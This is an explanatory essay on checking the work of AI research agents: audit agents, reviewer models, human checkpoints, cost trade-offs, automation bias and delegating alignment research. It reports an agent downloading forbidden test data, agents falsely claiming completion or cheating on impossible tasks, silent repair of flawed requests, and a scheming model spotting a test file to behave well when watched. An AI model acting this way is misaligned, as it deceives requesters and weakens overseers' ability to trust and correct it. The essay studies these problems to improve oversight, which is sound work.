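An audit agent can also help a human reviewer. Eight people each had an hour to find errors that researchers had inserted into a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each, while the four who also had an audit agent and the research record found an average of 3.5. In the second group, 19 of the 33 reported problems matched no inserted error, though some of these may have been real. Outside this test, an audit agent traced a real problem to the research agent's download of test data that it had been told to avoid.

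These are good results for catching a report that misrepresents the work, but a flawed specification creates no mismatch between the report and the work. In the wind turbine workshop, the wrong crane rule was in the request, the programs and the results, so an auditor comparing them would have confirmed every claim. Queen and colleagues similarly note that their score measures the detection of errors against the record, not scientific correctness. Half of the claims in their test were false, presumably a much higher share than in most real reports.

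### Self-review, a second reviewer and an independent source

Self-review takes the fewest resources and has the weakest record. Of the 200 solutions that passed Aletheia's own verifier and received a definite grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Nobody graded the responses the verifier rejected, so its detection rate is unknown. In the 800 AutoResearchEval runs, agents that found a severe flaw in their own work often left it there.

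Zhou uses a reviewer model from a different company than the model that writes the code, because models tend to favour their own output. The reviewer keeps no memory between submissions, since claims of earlier approval can make a model more likely to approve vulnerable code. Zhou planted 65 defects in the pipeline's analysis tools. Automatic checks stopped 18, and the reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes.

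Taverniers and colleagues found an even sharper trade-off when they added a critic to their simulation system, using a separate call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that wrote the input files. The critic caught all 12 planted contradictions between an input file and the request, none of which the existing checks covered. But it approved only one of 12 valid files. The researchers had set a minimum of 11 beforehand, and they left the critic out of their main evaluation.

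The last column of this table assumes that one piece of work in ten is faulty.

| Reviewer | Faults detected | Sound work rejected | Chance that a rejection is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the paper only (Luo and colleagues) | 47% | 44% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the paper, logs and code (Luo and colleagues) | 78% | 30% | 22% |
| Code reviewer from another company (Zhou) | 98% | 58% | 16% |
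| Critic for simulation inputs (Taverniers and colleagues) | 100% | 92% | 11% |

Rejecting everything would be right 10% of the time, so a rejection by the simulation critic carries almost no information. An approval can still be valuable. At Zhou's rates, about 0.6% of approved changes would be faulty, compared with 10% before review. A rejected tool goes back for revision, with up to five submissions by default, so false alarms there use extra time and computing. The simulation critic sent 11 of 12 valid files to a person, which defeats much of the purpose of automation. The four rows come from different tasks, so they do not rank the models.

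Using a different company's model reduces the risk that the author and the reviewer share habits, but it doesn't help with an error in the material they both receive. Zhou's reviewer judges code against a written brief, so if the brief specifies the wrong calculation, the reviewer will probably approve code that performs it correctly. Likewise, two unrelated models would both recover the Hubble constant assumed in the supernova file.

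A reconstruction helps most when it does not rely on the specification. In the gas example, a second agent that receives the specification will simulate 10 litres again. An agent that has not seen the specification and looks up the vessel in the manufacturer's data sheet will find 1.0 litre, and the disagreement will reveal the lost decimal point.

Such a reference is not always available, and it may itself be wrong. For Erdős's problem 75, the obvious original source contained the misstatement, and it took experts in the subject to recognize what he had meant. None of these studies measures how often reconstruction from original sources exposes a wrong specification, so its detection rate cannot be compared with those in the table.

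### Listing ambiguities before the work starts

The agent could also list every doubtful point in the request before it begins, as Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira proposed for factory models. The closest tests cover only parts of this idea.

*CFD Forge* includes a useful check that labels each simulation input as either stated by the user or inferred. From a request for supersonic flow over a step, the model extracted the three values the user had given (the flow speed and the step's height and position) and left the rest blank. Code then filled the blanks with defaults and added the labels, which a requester could read before the simulation starts. Oza and colleagues do not measure how often this would reveal a misunderstanding.

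The carbon dioxide system also stops for clarification if it detects an ambiguity that none of its rules resolves. In one test, Taverniers and colleagues requested two incompatible simulator features and ruled out the alternatives. The system sent the request to a person before writing any input. But the researchers already knew about this conflict and had built a check for it. They warn that an unspecified choice can go unnoticed if neither the language model nor a rule identifies it.

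If Aletheia had begun each Erdős solution with a list stating which kind of convolution it meant, a reader who knew the database's conventions could have rejected many of the 50 misreadings without studying the proof. The list would need to include definitions that the agent considers obvious, because an agent that sees only one meaning will not report an ambiguity. It might also increase false alarms, as the "flawed" status did for some models in the mechanics test. It would not have helped with problem 75 or the 10-litre vessel, where the wording was clear but wrong.

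## Where should people check the work, and what do they catch?

A person may have information that automatic checks lack, such as what the requester meant or the actual size of the vessel in the laboratory. But people are slow and expensive, and they miss a lot, so a pipeline can't stop for them at every step. It needs a few well-chosen checkpoints, where work stops until a person has approved, corrected or rejected it.

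### When a check pays for itself

On average, a check is worth making when

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × a

On the left, p is the chance that the work has a flaw, s is the share of flaws the reviewer catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. On the right, c is the cost of the review, f is the share of sound work that sets off a false alarm, and a is the cost of each false alarm.

Suppose 5% of tasks are flawed and a reviewer catches 60% of the flawed ones. Each review costs $200. The reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, and each false alarm costs $500. In 1,000 tasks, the reviewer catches 30 flawed tasks, misses 20, and raises 95 false alarms.

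| Over 1,000 tasks | Avoidable loss of $20,000 per flaw | Avoidable loss of $5,000 per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss avoided | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| Net result | $352,500 gained | $97,500 lost |

The check breaks even at a loss of $8,250 per flaw and is well worth making at $20,000, even though only 24% of the alarms are right. A reviewer who gets used to false alarms may start dismissing alarms, which lowers s.

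A second check is harder to justify. After the first one, 20 flaws remain in 1,000 tasks, so p is 2%. Even if a flaw costs $20,000, an equally good and fully independent second reviewer would save an average of $240 per task, which is less than the $249 the check costs.

False alarms can also use up most of the benefit. The AI models in the *DISCERN* study failed to accept 70% of sound data sets. At that false-alarm rate, the cost per task in the example rises from $247.50 to $532.50, against a benefit of $600.

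### Four places to stop

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer must see | What could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before work begins | The request, the values the agent filled in, and a rough estimate of the answer | A clear but wrong value, or a flaw that only data can reveal |
| Before a costly or irreversible step | The actual inputs, early outputs, and a result that would disprove the premise | A false premise that fits the early outputs |
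| When results conflict | Each analysis's assumptions and the original sources | An error that all the analyses share, since it causes no conflict |
| Before publication or reuse | The original request, the run behind each number, and the runs left out | An omission, or an error that the request and the paper share |

*MarkovSim*, the system that builds a simulation step by step, has a checkpoint before work begins. In the paper's example, a language model without the checkpoint was asked to simulate "a cube under uniaxial compression", with no other details. It immediately wrote a complete 193-line program, choosing a 10 mm cube, the stiffness of steel and a compression of 0.5 mm. With the checkpoint, the agent instead asked about the cube's size, material, load and supports, the units, the output the engineer wanted and whether to include gravity.

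The engineer then approves a specification, followed by a plan. The plan needs careful reading because the agent that builds the simulation receives only the plan and cannot check it against the specification.

### A trial of three human gates

The best evidence on checkpoints in AI-run research comes from social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two pipelines that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to study four large population data sets. The first ran without interruption, while the second stopped for a person to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the finished paper. The second also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the estimates, while the first used code the model wrote.

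Three experts who did not know which pipeline had produced each run found a critical failure in 72 of 100 uninterrupted runs and in 16 of 100 runs with human gates and fixed code. Questions that the data could not answer were the main failure in 17 of the uninterrupted runs and 4 of the others.

The drop from 72% to 16% exaggerates what the gates do. Part of it comes from the fixed code. Zhu and colleagues separated the two in another 80 runs:

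| | Failures with human gates | Failures without human gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Model-written code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Overall, 13 of 40 runs with gates failed, compared with 21 of 40 without. The gates probably helped, but chance could explain the difference.

The scoring also favours the gates, because a run counted as a success if a person refused to publish it because of a flaw. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 gated runs used a method that could not support a causal claim, yet only 16 counted as failures. Refusals probably account for most of the difference. A refusal stops a bad paper, as a gate should, but leaves the requester without an answer. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long the reviewers took, so we can't put their results into the cost rule.

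### Do early checks save more?

When a flaw enters at the start, catching it there keeps all the later work from being wasted. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) reported that, in large software projects, fixing a requirements error after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as fixing it at the start. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili put the ratio closer to five to one for small, noncritical systems.

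In 2017, Tim Menzies and colleagues cast doubt on the general rule that issues take substantially more effort to resolve when teams deal with them later. They studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not consistently find this effect.

The repairs in *MarkovSim* suggest how both findings could be true. Eight faults passed the check at the step where they arose and entered the model. The system made 17 repair attempts, about two per fault, and fixed seven of the faults. The eighth, a unit mismatch, surfaced only when the agent extracted the results, after it had built nearly the whole model. The attempted repair damaged the model, and the run ended without an answer. Late repairs usually took little work in these runs, but one ruined the run. Eight faults are too few to estimate how often that happens.

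An early check also has less information to work with. In one of the gated runs, the system proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with people in cities. The question was sensible and passed the first gate. Only the data could show that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison could not isolate its effect. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem, and a person at the publication gate stopped the paper.

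The best place for a check therefore depends on s as well as L. Suppose 5% of tasks are flawed, and a reviewer catches 30% of the flaws before work begins, saving $20,000 each, or 60% after a small pilot run, saving $15,000 each. The early check then saves an average of $300 per task, and the later one $450. But an early check is still better for a contradiction that is fully visible in the request, like the one in the gas problem.

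### When should an agent ask?

Once a simulation is under way, the *MarkovSim* agent asks the engineer for help when it is uncertain, when a decision is important enough to need an engineer's judgement, or when a step still fails after a fixed number of attempts.

In 18 runs, the system stopped for review 134 times, about seven per run. The reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8 standing in for a human engineer, approved the work 107 times and corrected it 27 times. All 27 corrections concerned what the model was meant to represent, such as the direction of a load, not the software. This is encouraging because intent is the hardest thing to check automatically. But since no person reviewed the work, the experiment does not measure what a human would catch.

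Both conditions depend on the agent noticing that something is difficult or important. The agents that doubled a factory's demand a second time were probably neither uncertain nor stuck. It would be safer for the requester to decide in advance which steps always need approval, such as any that use up a sample or book an expensive instrument. In the A-Lab, a compulsory stop after the first few failed recipes for BaGdCrFeO₆ would have let a chemist question the target's stability before the later runs.

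A reviewer at such a stop needs to see results as well as settings. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who directed a team of agents through three sessions of X-ray measurements on films of nanoparticles. The scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The setting was correct, but the program was not applying it, and the scientist noticed on a live plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid.

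Of the specialist agents' errors that somebody caught, the scientist caught 12% in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. The true detection rates could be much lower, because these figures leave out errors that nobody caught. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, finding or fixing the error. An AI system reconstructed all this from the message logs, and the study covers one scientist at one instrument.

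### When results conflict

Conflicting results are a good reason to have a person check the work, as they were when three programs disagreed with the published model of the wind turbine workshop. But the reviewer may not find a mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics made 120 judgements of 40 analyses, without knowing that AI had produced them. They judged analyses on both sides of each question to be free of major methodological errors.

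The reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another set of reviewers might well have passed different analyses.

If two sound methods give opposite answers, the question may be underspecified. The reviewer then has to find the choices that made the answers differ and ask the requester which ones fit the question. Having more agents vote would hide the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

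### How much do reviewers catch?

Scientists already rely most on the last checkpoint, before publication or reuse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises controlled trials in which human peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. If the catch rate s is 25% instead of 60%, the break-even loss in the cost example rises from $8,250 to $19,800.

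People did even worse when Queen and colleagues tested reviewers on an AI-written paper with inserted errors. The four reviewers without an audit agent reported 21 problems, only one of which matched an inserted error, although four people is a very small sample.

An AI's answer can also make people worse at judging the evidence in front of them. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result and discount information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

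| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reading mammograms is different from checking research, and wrong suggestions were unusually frequent in this experiment. But the readers, like reviewers at a checkpoint, saw the machine's answer together with the evidence. More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Asking reviewers to write down their own estimate before they see the agent's might make them less likely to follow a wrong answer, though this experiment did not test that.

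The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A checkpoint where approval takes one click but rejection requires a written report therefore encourages people to approve.

### Better displays and less checking

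The one direct test of showing reviewers an agent's assumptions found little benefit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In the first, people supervised the agent as it worked out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

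The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the answer. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, a list of assumptions may not help much unless the reviewer compares it with something.

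Checking already takes considerable time. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions. People may spend less time checking if they expect few errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests what happens when reviewers trust a drafter too much. The reviewers, who appear to have been AI models, checked briefs before they went to a client. Some were told that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of their 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figure through. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes later, assuming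 that each wrong figure loses 600 minutes.

If people behave similarly, a reviewer's s depends on p. As agents improve, p falls, and reviewers who see fewer flaws may stop looking for them, which would lower s too. A laboratory could measure s by planting known flaws in a few tasks, although these may be easier to find than real ones.

### What to show the last reviewer

Before publication, the reviewer needs to know which run produced each number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) finds that most unsupported numbers in papers by AI research agents are in the agent's files but belong to a different result. A check that only looks for the number in the files accepts 87–95% of these.

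Missing information is even harder to catch, because the reviewer has nothing to look at. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI reviewer found were all deletions. Giving the reviewer a list of everything the request called for would make at least some omissions visible.

Results need their own check before they are reused, even within one project. In a genetics study by Queen and colleagues, a biologist chose or edited the hypothesis for each round of work. In the third round, the system needed to identify genes that descend from a common ancestor, but it grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as one family. This undermined the round's conclusion, and an audit found the mistake only later. The biologist's checkpoint between rounds was in the right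 place, but a reviewer who reads only the findings won't see how the system defined its terms.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, similarly criticizes developers for often presenting a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person verifies, what they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy.

### Can the requester check their own request?

The person who approves the work is often the person who wrote the request, and may miss a mistake they made in it. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites some evidence for this worry, a finding that people gave more weight to an AI's inaccurate estimates when these matched their own initial errors.

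This could make a worthwhile check cost more than it saves. In the cost example, suppose a colleague would catch 60% of flaws but the requester would catch only 20% of their own. If each flaw loses $20,000, the colleague's review saves $600 per task, while the requester's saves $200, which is less than the $247.50 it costs.

But the objection applies to some flaws much more than others. The requester is the best reviewer of ambiguous wording, because nobody else knows what they meant. The person who wrote "demand has doubled" could have told the agents that the factory model already included the increase. The requester is a poor reviewer when they hold a false belief or have copied a wrong number. Someone who believes that the vessel holds 10 litres, for example, will approve a specification that says so.

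Those cases need a second person or an outside source. In the X-ray experiments, the agents caught several of the scientist's own mistakes. The lead agent spotted a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and another agent confirmed the error. An agent also used measurements of a calibration material to find that the scientist had given an inaccurate distance between the sample and the detector. When the scientist said that no data existed yet, the lead agent pointed to the files. The calibration and the files worked as checks because they did not depend on what the scientist believed. Luthra and colleagues don't report how many of the scientist's mistakes went unnoticed.

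A fresh reviewer is not enough if the evidence doesn't reveal the error. *MarkovSim* used a new copy of its AI engineer for every review, with no memory of earlier approvals and no access to the building agent's diagnoses. The new copy still approved the stress value with the wrong sign.

### More proposals than anyone can test

Checkpoints also compete for people and equipment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents are creating a validation bottleneck in science because they make hypotheses and candidate solutions easy to produce, while testing remains slow and expensive. Even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. The company therefore wants governments to fund more experimental facilities and automated laboratories, and peer reviewers to be able to use agents.

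The basic argument is convincing, although the article supports it mainly with examples and interviews with the company's own staff. In one example, a Stanford researcher picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. Tests on human liver cells showed no benefit from the researcher's choices, while two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked the scarring. Without the tests, nobody could have known which of the five to pursue.

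More laboratory capacity won't help with a flawed question. In the enzyme example, a hundred robots would all confirm that the yellow colour is strongest at pH 9. DeepMind says computers can do much of the validation in mathematics. But mathematicians had to find out that most of the technically correct solutions that its Aletheia agent gave to Erdős problems answered an unintended question.

When laboratory time is scarce, a flawed experiment also displaces a sound one. This raises L in the cost rule and makes a check before the experiment more valuable. When reviewers are scarce, c rises because each review keeps an expert from doing another. Both shortages favour a short check of the question before the work joins the queue.

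### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to move part of the burden from reviewers to authors. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee says AI now lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The 2027 conference therefore requires a video with every submission. It also limits each author to five submissions and makes all submissions public, with the authors' names.

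STOC's *Author Video Instructions* describes a 20–30 minute video that must show at least one author presenting the work. The video should cover the problem, its relevance, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare it but not to present it. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

This could expose some answers to the wrong question. An author who has to explain why a problem was difficult may notice that the version the AI solved is trivial. But an author who has misunderstood the problem can explain the wrong version fluently, and a good speaker may make a proof seem more trustworthy than it is. The instructions also require the paper to stand on its own, so a video can't correct an error in it.

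The rules have not kept submissions down. The committee expected 1,200–1,600, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the public list for STOC 2027 shows 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watched each video. It is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers find papers that their authors don't understand, because authors won't learn the decisions until February 1, 2027.

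## Which research can be delegated to AI when specifications may be flawed?

People can't check everything that agents produce, so a laboratory also has to decide what to delegate. It could delegate broadly and verify the results, delegate the execution while people choose and check the question, or withhold autonomy wherever errors are hard to recognise. Each choice makes a different party responsible for noticing a flawed specification.

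### The case for each position

The argument for broad delegation is strongest where a computer can score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that a shortage of human researchers holds back AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Their agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on one open problem. The paper concludes that automating this kind of research is "already practical". In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If a test reliably separates good methods from bad ones, it makes sense to let agents try many methods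 and keep the best.

People still chose the tests, however. Even these proponents of broad delegation keep one part of the specification for themselves, the measure of success.

OpenAI says it currently takes the middle position. In its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. In November 2025, OpenAI had called expert oversight essential because GPT-5 could produce plausible but false mechanisms and proofs. That reason weakens as models improve. A better reason for leaving the question with people is that only the requester knows some of the necessary information, such as whether a factory model already includes a doubling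 of demand.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the strongest case for caution. In most fields, they argue, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, so a project can recover from them. Alignment research on very capable AI can't rely on this, because the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system in use. Agents would therefore have to get certain judgements right the first time, and training them on human approval doesn't ensure this when human judgement is unreliable. They present this as a research problem and do not propose a ban, but their argument implies that agents should not have the final say on those judgements until the problem is solved.

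### What a completed task shows

The best-known figures on delegation come from OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase does not show how much the agents themselves improved.

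These figures are good evidence that agents now do a large amount of useful, well-defined work. OpenAI also asked 101 people a hypothetical question about the value of agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent considered three months with frontier agents worth giving up 40% of the team's staff. So by the researchers' own account, the agents save much more work than they create.

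The figures are much weaker evidence of whether an agent would notice a flawed specification. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, ten of them flawed, and two agents each complete 45 of the 90 sound ones. The first agent also silently repairs all ten flawed requests and returns answers, while the second reports the flaws and waits for a person. If nobody notices the repairs, the first agent's success rate is 55% and the second's is 45%, because a task that needs a person's reply does not count as completed without intervention. The measure would favour the first agent, even though its silent repairs make it more dangerous in a pipeline.

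Such a repair could go unnoticed under the method used for the September report. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so a wrong answer that looked fine to the researcher at the time could count as a success. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. The November estimates use an updated method, so they are not directly comparable with the September figures.

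An agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an experiment that ran ten models in the agent software Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Agents behave similarly on impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by the models' developers in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completion in 29% of attempts. Both models are several versions old, but honest reports matter most when a task has no valid solution.

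### Good engineering, poor research judgement

Two studies of whole research projects support a distinction between carrying out research and judging it. *NeuriCo*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system that takes an idea through literature review, data gathering, experiments and analysis. Over 20 weeks, its developers carried out 180 agent runs on more than 60 ideas submitted through a weekly competition. The agents were good at summarising literature and selecting data, and they reported honestly when an experiment found no effect. But the developers conclude that the agents "execute well, but they cannot judge research quality".

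*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines two projects in much more detail. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, and had original authors grade the result. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables have shifted from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments.

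The agents did almost all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, although people had to patch one bug in the agent software. Yet the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to faults in the design, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions.

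The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents received AI-written reviews that raised many of the objections the human graders later made. In response, they narrowed their claims and added caveats, much as the agents in AutoResearchEval often left flaws in place after finding them.

The table-data project is the most relevant case for flawed specifications. The agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and never changed direction in the remaining 100-plus hours. It then argued that no detector of the requested kind could exist, which the human grader called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. In effect, the agent wrongly reported that the question was flawed, mistaking its own failure for evidence that the problem had no solution.

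To handle ill-posed problems well, an agent must be able to distinguish those two situations. In the gas example, it can prove the contradiction with one line of arithmetic. Open-ended research usually allows no such proof, so a report that "this can't be done" is only as reliable as the search behind it. A requester who receives such a report should ask what the agent tried and which approaches remain untested.

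Kirgis and colleagues link the agents' uncreative responses to language models' known tendency not to question the premise of a request. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the questions contained no planted false premises. It also offers only limited evidence about current models, because it used only two questions, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the core researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced most of the failures, so the choice of software is unlikely to explain them. The coauthors still disagree about whether the problem is a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on one idea.

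The division between what agents execute and what humans judge may also be changing. According to The Rundown AI, people interviewed at OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

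A laboratory also can't assume that its agents will execute a sound plan faithfully just because agents elsewhere did. The agents in the two case studies did not misrepresent their experiments, whereas most of the agent-written papers that Lee and colleagues tested failed on honesty. Helper agents in the case studies did invent or misreport results five times, but a lead agent instructed to double-check their work caught all five. Such instructions may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. Lee and colleagues also found that agents that worked longer did not necessarily produce better papers.

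### When a wrong measure of safety looks like success

Alignment research is a hard case because researchers can't safely test whether a future model would cause harm when it has the chance. Instead, they use substitutes such as honesty tests, examinations of a model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the future model. This judgement is part of the specification, and a mistake in it can make a dangerous model look safe.

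Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how easily this could happen. An agent writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it can infer that it is being tested and behave well. The code runs and the score is good, but the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

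A flawed measure does more damage once other research depends on it. If agents invent a measure of safety and later agents train models to score well on it, each improvement in the score may move the models further from what people wanted. Reviewers may not notice, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch.

Combining many studies does not remove an error they share. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming but all rely on one assumption about how such models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and each favourable result is twice as likely if it is not scheming. If the ten results are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

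Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass these tests as easily as an honest one. After ten favourable results, the chance of scheming is 9.2%, about 94 times what it would be if the assumption were certainly right. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would only lower it to 9.1%. A single study that tested the assumption would be more informative than those hundred papers.

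### Can the hard case be split into checkable parts?

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes that laboratories first automate the alignment research that is easy to evaluate through experiments or formal proofs, then use the results to help automate the more conceptual research. For example, AI agents could run large numbers of experiments on the methods people use to supervise AI. The results would make errors easier to see in the conceptual research.

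In the first test of this approach, Wen and colleagues' agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Their measure gives 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents had succeeded at the task as specified, but the task did not fully represent the intended use.

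Chen and colleagues guarded against this more carefully. They studied ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, agents developed training methods to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. A separate program calculated the scores, a monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, and one more benchmark was hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, models trained with the leading method outscored the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did well in most automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

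Chen and colleagues present this as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues because they use an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix works. Their answer is fairly convincing for these ten failures. Their comparison with human researchers is less convincing, since the 28 participants could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 methods.

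The study also shows that results depend heavily on the measure used. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. In another run, agents had to find unusually novel methods. For flattery, their best method scored at least as well as earlier ones on the benchmarks but did worse in the automated conversations. A laboratory that looked only at the benchmarks would have had no reason to reject it.

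These checks don't cover two parts of the problem. First, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. Second, somebody still has to judge how relevant each experiment is and how much the results depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues point out that dividing a judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and that current methods have no good way to recombine results that share uncertainties.

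A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised a related objection about ordinary science. The reader had found very different published numbers for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters. Choosing between them is partly a conceptual task, because it depends on what each experiment really measured. If that is true of a question about chemistry, the empirical half of alignment research will also contain judgements that no score can settle.

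Carlsmith's plan is still sensible, and laboratories can test it before they rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing with questions that experts can answer but non-experts find hard to judge. If non-experts reach the experts' answers with an agent's help, the supervision method works at least for that gap in knowledge. This would not show whether it also works when no human expert knows the answer.

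### Three tasks compared

The properties that make alignment research hard to delegate are present to some degree in other research.

| Property | Routine simulation | Exploratory data analysis | Safety evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity of the question | High, if the request gives every important input | Low, since finding a good question is part of the work | High for a named test, low for "is this model safe?" |
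| Independent reference | Often a measurement or a separately built model | Sometimes fresh data from another source | Available for some known failures, but not for the overall verdict |
| Reversibility | High until somebody acts on the result | High until follow-up work uses up samples or money | Low if release lets the model cause harm |
| Cost of error | Usually another run | Usually wasted follow-up work | Possibly catastrophic |

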